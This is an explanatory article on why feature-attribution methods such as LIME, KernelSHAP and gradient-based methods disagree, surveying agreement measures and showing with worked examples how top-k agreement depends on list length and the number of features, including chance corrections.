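# Disagreement between feature-attribution methods and the role of the number of features

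## Feature attributions and what it means for two of them to disagree

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a column in a table of loan applicants. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe an attribution as a division of credit or blame among the inputs. When a model is too complex to read directly, as most neural networks are, data scientists use attributions to look for errors and to explain decisions to customers and managers. Dozens of methods produce attributions, and they often rank different features highest for the same model and prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine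 Learning*, which introduced the name.

In an invented example, a bank estimates each loan applicant's risk with a weighted sum of five features, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. The bank refuses an applicant with a past bankruptcy, a low credit score and a salary slightly above average. The table gives the scores that two methods, KernelSHAP and Vanilla Gradient, would assign to the features.

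| Feature | Applicant's value | KernelSHAP | Vanilla Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past bankruptcy | +3.0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Credit score | −1.0 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Loan amount | +0.8 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Salary | +0.2 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Years in current job | −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

KernelSHAP ranks the bankruptcy first and gives salary almost no importance, while Vanilla Gradient ranks salary first and the bankruptcy fourth. Both columns are correct, because the two methods measure different things. The gradient is the change in risk per unit of change in a feature, and the KernelSHAP score is how far this applicant's own value moved the risk from the average. Still, an applicant who received only one of the lists would have a different idea of why the bank refused, depending on which list it was.

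### Six attribution methods

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Four are gradient-based, meaning they use the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, so the team could not run them on random forests or boosted trees. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, are perturbation-based. They change the input and record how the output changes, which works on any model.

Vanilla Gradient is the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to one input, or the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented it for image classifiers as a "saliency map" of the pixels.

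Gradient times Input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) treats the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. A feature whose value is zero therefore scores zero, whatever its role in the prediction.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* because the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They saw little further change in the attribution maps beyond 50 copies.

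Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient of the model F along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from the baseline. The score for feature i is therefore (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

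LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) fits a small linear model around the prediction. It switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's output each time, and runs a regression that gives more weight to variants close to the original input. The coefficients are the features' scores, and the analyst sets a limit K on how many can be nonzero.

KernelSHAP uses the same regression on variants with features switched off, but weights the variants differently. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived weights that make the regression yield Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Both that paper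 and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) give a variant with m of M features switched on a weight proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, m) · m · (M − m)], where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from M. Variants with nearly all or nearly none of their features switched on get the largest weights.

### What counts as a feature

In a table, the features are usually the columns. Krishna and colleagues used two tables that are common in this literature. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with a commercial tool's rating of their risk of reoffending. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Even with tables like these, the analyst has some choice over the number of scored features, d, because a column with four categories can receive one score or four.

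Text and images allow a much wider choice of features. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the model's inputs from units that a person can understand, and LIME scores only those units. The news classifier in Krishna and colleagues' experiments turned each word into a vector of 300 numbers, but the attributions had one score per word. So d was the length of the sentence, which varied between inputs and averaged about 44 words.

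An image of 100 by 100 pixels has d = 10,000 if every pixel is a feature, but perhaps a few dozen features if the analyst first divides it into superpixels, connected regions that each receive a single score. In one study, Krishna and colleagues used superpixels for LIME and KernelSHAP and pixels for the gradient-based methods. They compared methods only within each group, so they did not directly compare LIME with Integrated Gradients, for example, on images.

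Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users cannot be expected to follow an explanation in which hundreds of features carry weight, even if they can inspect every weight. The usual remedy is a top-k list, which contains the k features with the largest scores, normally by absolute value. A feature that pushed strongly against the prediction can therefore make the list as easily as one that pushed for it. In the loan example with k = 2, KernelSHAP's list is bankruptcy and credit score, and Vanilla Gradient's is salary and credit score, so they share one feature out of two. With k = 3, the loan amount joins both lists, and they share two features out of three.

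The fraction k/d, here called the share, is the proportion of the input features that the list includes. For the loan example, a list of two of the five features has a share of 40%. A top-5 list has a share of 71% on COMPAS and 25% on German Credit. It would have a share of 4% on the gas measurements dataset, which has 128 features, the most of any table that Krishna and colleagues tried.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

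Krishna and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at technology and financial firms in the United States to find out what users of these methods mean by disagreement. All worked with LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods, 16 for more than two years. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often encountered some form of disagreement. The interviewees already used explanation tools every day, so these percentages should not be generalized to all data scientists.

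Twenty-one of the interviewees called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" in their work, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen also paid attention to the sign of each feature's contribution, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the relative order of particular features that interested them, such as whether salary outranks credit score in a loan approval.

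One interviewee had seen a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called that a clear disagreement. The credit score in the table above is also a disagreement by that standard, but its two signs are compatible because this applicant's low score raised their risk and a higher score would lower it. A mismatch in sign is a reason to check what each method computes before concluding that one is wrong.

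Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees (96%) said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients while SHAP returns Shapley values that sum to the probability of the predicted class. Their description of SHAP is slightly off. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the scores sum to the model's output only when a base value, the average prediction, is added. In the loan example, the KernelSHAP scores sum to 0.58, which is the gap between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's. The interviewees' conclusion still holds, and it is why measures of agreement mostly compare lists, orders and signs.

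### How they settle it

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions of a neural network trained on COMPAS, with all seven features shown. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The answers varied widely with the methods being compared. Everyone who saw Vanilla Gradient next to SmoothGrad found some agreement, while everyone who saw it next to Integrated Gradients found some disagreement.

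The researchers picked the cases, so the 68% doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. They say they chose cases with various levels of agreement, but according to their appendix, they chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods produced the most similar rankings. If the appendix is right, participants saw the case where each pair agreed most by that measure, and still mostly found disagreement.

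Participants who noticed any disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". They clearly favoured some methods over others, choosing KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient times Input 7.0%. The KernelSHAP figure must cover only pairs that included it, since 66.7% and 38% add up to more than 100%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another 32% said that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

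None of these is evidence about the model in question. Intuition is probably the riskiest, because a user needs an explanation most when the model has learned something unintuitive. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A reader who preferred the more intuitive of two explanations would have rejected the one that exposed the fault.

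Of the 19 participants who answered a question about their daily work, 14 said they encounter disagreements between explanations. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, which one participant described as "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two would use a further measure, such as a test of how faithfully each explanation reflects the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses (12 of 14) showed either arbitrary heuristics or no solution. This shows that these users lacked an accepted procedure, but the sample is too small to estimate a percentage for the whole profession.

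### Differences between models and between runs

Two other phenomena can look like disagreement between methods. The first is disagreement between models. In the preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) kept the attribution method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets, 35.4% of the comparisons between models with identical predictions gave feature rankings with a correlation below 0.5. In the preprint's illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main driver is prior convictions for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and age for a logistic regression. Both attributions can be correct because they describe different models. When several methods are applied to a single model, the difference has to come from the methods, each of which makes its own choices about what to measure and against what reference.

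The other is noise within one method. LIME and SmoothGrad draw random samples, as does KernelSHAP unless it covers every combination of features, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents evidence of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. To limit the noise, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores barely changed.

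That precaution takes more computation as features are added. COMPAS has seven features, which can be on or off in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all of them and return exact Shapley values. German Credit has twenty features and over a million combinations, so KernelSHAP had to estimate the values from a few thousand samples. An analyst who compares a dataset with few features to one with many, without checking for convergence, may therefore mistake sampling noise for disagreement between methods.

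### What the number of features changes

People tend to read the top 5 to 10 features of an attribution, although the number of input features varies widely between datasets. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, even if the methods that produced them are very different. With 128 features, two lists of five can have no features in common, and two random lists usually don't.

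Krishna and colleagues found less agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and less on text than on tables, and suggested that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows. There are at least two possible explanations for their finding. The methods may diverge more on wide inputs, or they may be as similar as before but overlap less because a list of the same length covers a smaller share of the features. To tell these apart, one needs to know how much overlap chance would produce at each list length k and number of features d, and whether measures that use the whole ranking show the same decline. The analyst also sets k, and partly d, and so can raise or lower the measured agreement without changing the model or the methods. Agreement between top-k lists is therefore hard to interpret unless both k and d are known.

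## How agreement between two attributions is measured

Krishna and colleagues turned their interviewees' criteria for disagreement into six measures. Four compare top-k lists, and the other two compare how the methods rank a set of features that the user chooses.

The six measures can give very different values for the same pair of attributions. In the invented example below, two methods score seven features for one prediction, and the features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

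| Feature | Method 1 score | Method 1 rank | Method 2 score | Method 2 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.40 | 1 | +0.35 | 1 |
| B | −0.30 | 2 | −0.15 | 3 |
| C | +0.20 | 3 | +0.30 | 2 |
| D | +0.10 | 4 | −0.09 | 5 |
| E | −0.08 | 5 | −0.04 | 6 |
| F | +0.05 | 6 | +0.12 | 4 |
| G | +0.01 | 7 | +0.02 | 7 |

### Measures on the top-k lists

Let T₁ and T₂ be the two top-k lists, and let r₁(f) and r₂(f) be the ranks that the two methods give to a feature f. The four top-k measures all count features and divide by k:

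- Feature agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k, where |T₁ ∩ T₂| is the number of features on both lists.
- Rank agreement = |{f in T₁ ∩ T₂ with r₁(f) = r₂(f)}| / k.
- Sign agreement = |{f in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same sign in both attributions}| / k.
- Signed rank agreement = |{f in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same rank and the same sign}| / k.

With k = 5, method 1's list is A, B, C, D, E and method 2's is A, C, B, F, D. The lists share four features, so feature agreement is 0.8. Only A has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.2. A, B and C have the same sign in both lists but D does not, so sign agreement is 0.6. A matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.2.

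All four measures divide by k, so a feature missing from one list lowers all of them. A rank agreement of 0.2 at k = 5 could come from two lists of the same five features in different orders, or from two lists with only one feature in common. Reporting feature agreement alongside the stricter measures helps distinguish these cases. In the example, one of the four shared features keeps its position and three of the four keep their sign.

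A single new feature at the top of a list can reduce rank agreement to 0. If one method's top five features are A, B, C, D, E and the other's are F, A, B, C, D, both methods put A, B, C and D in the same order. Feature agreement is 0.8 because the lists share four of their five features, but rank agreement is 0 because each shared feature is one place lower in the second list.

The 2024 version of the paper by Krishna and colleagues adds weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit to shared features whose ranks differ. Each shared feature contributes 1 − |r₁(f) − r₂(f)| / k instead of 1 or 0, and the sum is again divided by k. In the seven-feature example, A contributes 1, while B, C and D, each one place apart, contribute 0.8 each. The total is 3.4, which divided by 5 gives 0.68, compared with 0.2 for plain rank agreement.

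Feature agreement depends on k even in an example this small. As k goes from 1 to 7, it is 1, 0.5, 1, 0.75, 0.8, 1 and 1. It reaches 1 at k = 3 because both methods have A, B and C as their top three features, and falls at k = 4 because they rank different features fourth.

### Measures on a chosen set of features

Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings of a set of n features. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6 Σ (r₁(f) − r₂(f))² / (n(n² − 1)). It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example, the squared rank differences over all seven features add up to 8, so the coefficient is 1 − 48/336 = 0.857.

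Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Seven features form 21 pairs, and the methods disagree on three of them (B and C, D and F, E and F), so the agreement is 18/21, which is coincidentally 0.857 again. Pairwise rank agreement ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 for unrelated rankings, whereas rank correlation averages 0.

Krishna and colleagues intended both measures for features that interest the user, but computed them over all features for their tabular and text data. The choice of features can change the result considerably. For D, E and F alone, the rank correlation in the example is −0.5 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.33, because method 1 ranks F last of the three and method 2 ranks it first.

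Analysts must also choose whether to rank features by signed score or by absolute value. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) used absolute values to measure agreement in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, where they trained neural networks to produce attributions that agree more. If an analyst instead passes the signed scores to a standard Spearman function, a strongly negative feature is ranked last. In the example, this gives a correlation of 0.79 rather than 0.857.

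Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, so swapping the features ranked 1 and 2 counts the same as swapping those ranked 127 and 128. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii criticise two closely related distances for this: Spearman's footrule, which adds up the differences in rank, and Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs in opposite order. Pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's tau expressed as the fraction of pairs in the same order.

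When there are many features, agreement measures computed over all of them can hide a complete change at the top. Suppose two methods rank 128 features identically, except that the top five and the next five have swapped places. Their top-5 lists have nothing in common, so feature agreement is 0, but the rank correlation over all 128 features is 0.999 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.997.

To focus on the top-ranked features, Krishna and colleagues also computed rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement on the union of the two top-k lists. In the seven-feature example with k = 5, the union is A to F, the rank correlation is 0.77 and the pairwise agreement is 0.80. Both measures give low values when the lists overlap little, because a feature that only one method ranked highly necessarily counts as a disagreement. In the 128-feature case, the union contains ten features and the correlation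 on it is −0.52, the highest value possible for two top-5 lists with no common feature, however similar the full rankings are.

### Agreement@k

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, proposed a measure that covers any number of methods at once. They worked with a text classifier, so their features are tokens (words or parts of words). If m methods each select their top k tokens, the relevance r(w) of a token w is the fraction of the methods that selected it. Agreement@k is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selected:

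agreement@k = Σ r(w) / (number of tokens with r(w) > 0)

Kamp and colleagues leave out the tokens that no method selected because agreement on unimportant tokens would inflate the score. They then average the scores over all sentences to get the agreement for the dataset.

The numerator is always k, since m methods make m × k selections and each selection adds 1/m. The score therefore depends only on how many different tokens the lists contain between them. For two methods with z tokens in common, that number is 2k − z, and

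agreement@k = k / (2k − z).

Agreement@k is 5/6, or 0.83, for the seven-feature example at k = 5. Two lists with nothing in common score 0.5. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap between sets, has the same denominator but uses the overlap as the numerator, z / (2k − z). It is 0.67 in the example and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Agreement@k is always halfway between the Jaccard index and 1.

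This makes published values easy to misread. An agreement@k of 0.60 between two methods corresponds to a feature agreement of only 0.33, which means they share a third of their top-k tokens. The lowest possible score is 1/m, where m is the number of methods compared, so it is 0.5 for two methods and 0.17 for six.

The definition has the practical advantage of working even when the lists have different lengths. Kamp and colleagues needed this because they let k vary with the method and the sentence, which leaves feature agreement with no obvious denominator. The score still needs careful interpretation, since it is 0.71 when all three tokens on one list appear on a list of seven.

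Kamp and colleagues describe the top tokens as those with the highest attribution values, without mentioning absolute values. If the values keep their signs, tokens that count against the prediction rank below those that support it. In the example, the top three tokens by signed value are A, C and D for method 1 and A, C and F for method 2, so agreement@3 is 0.75. By absolute value, the top three are A, B and C for both methods, so agreement@3 is 1.

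### Weighting the top without a hard cut-off

A top-k list counts the feature at rank k in full and the feature at rank k + 1 not at all, even if their scores are nearly equal. People who compare search engines have the same problem. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) addressed it with rank-biased overlap, which gives high ranks more weight than low ones.

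Rank-biased overlap rests on a simple model of a reader who goes down both rankings at the same time. After each rank, the reader continues with probability p and stops otherwise. Let A(t) be the fraction of the top t features that the two rankings share, which is just feature agreement at k = t. The measure is the average overlap at the point where the reader stops:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

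On average the reader stops at rank 1/(1 − p), which is five features for p = 0.8 and ten for p = 0.9. If depths beyond the last feature count as full agreement, the seven-feature example gives 0.85 with p = 0.5, 0.88 with p = 0.8 and 0.92 with p = 0.9. The analyst has to choose p instead of k.

Webber and colleagues designed the measure for rankings where only the top ranks are known. It gives a base score that can only rise as more ranks become visible, and a maximum score that can only fall. In the example, with p = 0.8, someone who saw only the top five features of each list and didn't know how many followed could place the value between 0.70 and 0.88. Webber and colleagues also extended the measure to tied ranks and to lists of different lengths.

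The assumption that depths beyond the last feature count as full agreement matters when there are few features. Two rankings of the same seven features must overlap completely at depth seven, even if one is the reverse of the other. With p = 0.8, two opposite rankings of seven features score 0.39, while two opposite rankings of 128 features score practically 0. Rank-biased overlap removes the hard cut-off, but it still depends on the number of features.

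Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, kept the cut-off at k and instead made the comparison sensitive to order inside the lists. They objected to plain overlap because it makes two top-10 lists that are exact reverses of each other look very close. Their simplest remedy is to compute the overlap at every depth from 1 to k and average it. In the seven-feature example at k = 5, the average of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.8 is 0.81. Two reversed lists of the same five features have a feature agreement of 1 but an average overlap of only 0.42. (The paper states this as a distance, which is 1 minus the average.)

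They also adapted Kendall's tau to lists that do not contain the same items. The distance increases by 1 for each pair of features, taken from either list, that the two lists put in opposite orders. A feature on a list counts as ahead of any feature missing from it, so a pair can add to the distance even when one list contains only one of the two. The order is unknown only when both features are on one list and neither is on the other. Such a pair adds a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 is the optimistic choice and ½ the neutral one. The example has no such pair, and its distance is 3, from the same three pairs as before. With a penalty of 0, the distance between two top-5 lists with nothing in common is 25, so the example's distance is 12% of that.

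The footrule version places every missing feature at a fixed position, usually k + 1, and adds up the differences in rank. In the example, the sum is 6 out of a possible 30, or 20%.

Fagin and colleagues thought that two lists with the same items in opposite order should fall about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common. At k = 5, the distance between two reversed lists is 40% of the maximum under both the footrule version and the Kendall version with a penalty of 0.

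When several methods are compared, the Kendall version only roughly guarantees that two lists close to a third are also close to each other. For example, the list (A, B) is at distance 1 from (A, C), and (A, C) is at distance 2 from (C, D), but (A, B) and (C, D) are at least 4 apart. The footrule version with a fixed position obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two lists never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third.

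Fagin and colleagues also tested how well one measure predicts another, using top-10 lists drawn from 20 items. They scored the remaining uncertainty on a scale with a maximum of 2. Knowing the plain overlap left an uncertainty of between 0.99 and 1.47 about each of eight other measures, while knowing any one of those eight left between 0.36 and 0.58 about the overlap. The overlap is easier to predict partly because it can take only eleven values. Still, a study that reports feature agreement alone gives readers a poor idea of how well the orders match.

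All of these list distances depend only on the two top-k lists. That suits search engines, where nobody knows how many pages there are to rank. With attributions, the analyst usually has the complete ranking, but a list distance ignores everything below the top k. If k is 5 and there are 128 features, it treats a feature ranked sixth the same as one ranked last.

### What the measures leave out

The table gives the value of each measure for the seven-feature example, with k = 5 where a cut-off applies. The last column concerns features on neither top-5 list, which in the example means only G.

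| Measure | Value | Uses order | Uses sign | Uses features on neither list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | No | No | No |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | Exact positions only | No | No |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | No | Yes | No |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | Exact positions only | Yes | No |
| Weighted rank agreement | 0.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Rank correlation, all features | 0.857 | Yes | No | Yes |
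| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 0.857 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank correlation, union of lists | 0.77 | Yes | No | No |
| Pairwise rank agreement, union of lists | 0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement@k | 0.83 | No | No | No |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes, with low weight |
| Average overlap to depth 5 | 0.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Top-k Kendall distance (0 = identical) | 0.12 | Yes | No | No |
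| Top-k footrule distance (0 = identical) | 0.20 | Yes | No | No |

Only two of these measures, sign agreement and signed rank agreement, use the signs of the scores. If method 2 returned method 1's scores with every sign reversed, these two would be 0 and all the others would indicate a perfect match.

These measures use the size of the scores only to rank the features. Krishna and colleagues chose this deliberately, because their interviewees regarded raw scores from different methods as incomparable. Rescaling an attribution therefore doesn't affect the measured agreement, but near-ties count as much as large gaps. Method 1 gives D, E and F absolute scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, so a little sampling noise could reorder them and change which features make the top five.

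Pearson correlation between the raw scores, unlike rank correlation, uses their relative sizes, and the two measures can contradict each other. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a pair of attributions with a Pearson correlation of 1 whose rankings by magnitude differ greatly. Another pair has identical magnitudes, and therefore a rank correlation of 1, but a Pearson correlation of −0.83. They concluded that neither measure was sufficient and trained their networks on a mixture of the two.

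The six original definitions include no rule for exact ties. Schwarzschild and colleagues give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, which is enough to compute rank correlation but doesn't determine which tied features belong on a top-k list. Ties are common because Gradient times Input and LIME can both give several features a score of zero. If LIME returns three nonzero scores and the analyst asks for the top five features, the software has to choose the other two arbitrarily. If it chooses them by column order for both methods, it can create agreement that doesn't come from the methods' scores.

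Deciding whether two attributions disagree requires a threshold for each measure. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of their other five measures is below 0.75. By that standard, the two methods in the example agree by feature agreement, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, and disagree by the other three measures. The 0.75 threshold for feature agreement is less demanding when k is close to the number of features. On COMPAS, two top-5 lists always share at least three features, so feature agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a single prediction counts as a disagreement only when the lists share only three.

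## How top-k agreement depends on k and on the number of features

Two methods that ranked the seven COMPAS features at random would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 at k = 5. With 128 features, they would average 0.04.

### Agreement between random rankings

If two rankings of d features are independent and every order is equally likely in each, then each of the k features on the first top-k list has a probability of k/d of appearing on the second. The lists therefore share k × k/d = k²/d features on average. Dividing by k gives the average feature agreement expected by chance, k/d, which is the share of all features that each list contains.

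The number of shared features follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Fury, Batliwalla and colleagues, in *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, derived it by counting. There are C(k, z) ways to choose z shared features from the first list, and C(d − k, k − z) ways to fill the rest of the second list with features that the first one left out. Dividing by the C(d, k) possible second lists gives

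P(z shared features) = C(k, z) × C(d − k, k − z) / C(d, k).

When each method picks its top five of seven features, there are 21 possible second lists, ignoring order. Ten of them share three features with the first list, ten share four, and one shares all five. The average overlap across the 21 lists is 75/21, or about 3.57 features.

The chance level of rank agreement doesn't depend on k. Two random rankings of d features have the same feature at any given position with probability 1/d, so the expected fraction of matches in the top k positions is also 1/d. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement on COMPAS falls as k increases. Since the chance level is constant, the methods must match more often in the top positions than further down.

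If the signs are random as well, half of the shared features have matching signs on average, so sign agreement averages k/(2d) and signed rank agreement averages 1/(2d). Two random rankings are equally likely to put a pair of features in the same order or in opposite orders, so pairwise rank agreement averages 1/2.

The rank correlation between two random rankings of d features averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1). If each set of ranks is shifted and scaled so that the values add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, the correlation is Σ aᵢbᵢ, where the b values are in random order. Each bᵢ² averages 1/d, and each product bᵢbⱼ of two different values averages −1/(d(d − 1)), because the b values add up to 0. The products aᵢaⱼ over all i ≠ j add up to −1 for the same reason. The average squared correlation is therefore 1/d + 1/(d(d − 1)) = 1/(d − 1).

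Feature agreement also has a minimum above zero when k is more than half of d. Two lists that share z features contain 2k − z different features in total, and that number cannot exceed d. So z is at least 2k − d, and feature agreement is at least (2k − d)/k. For five of seven features, this gives the minimum of 0.6 already seen on COMPAS. When k is three quarters of d, the minimum is 0.67 and the chance level is 0.75.

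The table gives these values for several numbers of features. The first three rows with more than seven features correspond to German Credit, the average news text in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, and the gas measurements dataset.

| d | Feature agreement by chance, k = 5 | Floor, k = 5 | Feature agreement by chance, k = 10 | Rank agreement by chance, any k | Pairwise rank agreement by chance | Rank correlation by chance (standard deviation) |
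| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.6 | – | 0.143 | 0.5 | 0 (0.41) |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0 (0.23) |
| 44 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 0 (0.15) |
| 128 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.008 | 0.5 | 0 (0.09) |
| 1000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 (0.03) |

A fixed threshold for agreement is therefore much easier to pass when a table has few features than when it has many. To pass Krishna and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 at k = 5, two lists must share at least four features. Two random lists do so 52% of the time with seven features, about once in 200 cases with 20 features, and about once in 430,000 with 128.

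The rank correlation between random rankings averages zero for any number of features d, but its spread shrinks as d grows. A correlation of 0.4 between a single pair of rankings is about one standard deviation above chance with seven features, and more than twelve with 1,000.

Averaging over many predictions narrows this spread only if the predictions provide independent evidence. They may not, because some methods may rank the features in almost the same order for every defendant. Two such methods with unrelated orders could, by chance, have an average correlation of 0.4 over a thousand defendants, with a tiny standard error. The small standard error would mean that the average is precise for those predictions, but it wouldn't rule out chance as the reason the two methods' usual orders are similar.

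### Inputs of different lengths

In text, d varies between inputs, so the chance level also varies if k is fixed. Kamp and colleagues used sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens, with an average of 21. Human annotators highlighted four tokens on average, so k = 4 is a natural choice. At that k, the chance level of feature agreement is 0.80 for the shortest input, 0.19 for one of average length and 0.04 for the longest. Agreement on the shortest input cannot fall below 0.75.

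Kamp and colleagues call the resulting rise in agreement on short inputs a sentence length bias. To remove it, a researcher has to compute the chance level for each input separately and then average, because computing it once from the average length gives a different result. For example, with k = 11, texts of 22 and 66 words have chance levels of 0.50 and 0.17, which average 0.33, while a text of the average length, 44 words, has a chance level of 0.25.

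### Correcting for chance

The usual correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

chance-corrected agreement = (feature agreement − k/d) / (1 − k/d).

Identical lists score 1 and random lists average 0. The formula is undefined at k = d because both lists then contain every feature.

This is the same quantity as a well-known index from feature selection, the task of choosing which inputs a model should use at all. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted to know whether a selection procedure would choose the same features if she ran it again on different splits of the data. She asked for an index that rises with the overlap, has fixed limits, and has a constant value for random subsets. For two subsets of size k with r features in common, out of n features in total, her index is

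(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by k turns r into r/k, which is feature agreement, and k²/n into k/n, which is the share. The result is the formula above with n in place of d.

In the seven-feature example from the previous section, the top-5 lists share four features, so feature agreement is 0.8. The chance level is 0.714, which makes the corrected agreement 0.086/0.286 = 0.3. With the same feature agreement of 0.8, the corrected agreement would be 0.73 for 20 features and 0.79 for 128.

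The large drop from 0.8 to 0.3 makes sense given the features that the lists leave out. Method 1 leaves out F and G, and method 2 leaves out E and G. Choosing five features out of seven is the same as choosing two to leave out, and the methods agree on only one of those two. Feature agreement on the omitted features is therefore 0.5, against a chance level of 2/7, which also corrects to 0.3. Corrected agreement is always the same for the k features on the lists as for the d − k features off them.

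The reason is that corrected agreement is itself a correlation. If each method's list is written as a column with a 1 for every feature on the list and a 0 for every other feature, the Pearson correlation between the two columns equals the corrected agreement. Swapping the ones and zeros in both columns leaves it unchanged. The proof above for rank correlation also applies to these columns, so corrected agreement between random lists has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1) at every k. With seven features that is 0.41, so a corrected agreement of 0.3 on a single prediction could easily arise by chance.

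Most of the other measures can be corrected in the same way. The next table applies the correction to the seven-feature example, using k = 5 for measures with a cut-off and treating signs as coin flips. The chance level is (2k² + 1)/(3kd) for weighted rank agreement, (k + 1)/(2d) for average overlap, and (1 − pᵈ)/(d(1 − p)) for rank-biased overlap.

| Measure | Value in the example | Chance level | Corrected value |
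| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted rank agreement | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Agreement@k | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Average overlap to depth 5 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 0.857 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
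| Rank correlation, all features | 0.857 | 0 | 0.857 |

Agreement@k has the highest chance level in the table, and only rank agreement and signed rank agreement score lower after the correction for chance. Measures that use the order of the features over a range of depths score higher because the two attribution methods mostly swap features with neighbouring ranks, and one of these swaps happens to cross the k = 5 cutoff, which lowers the plain overlap.

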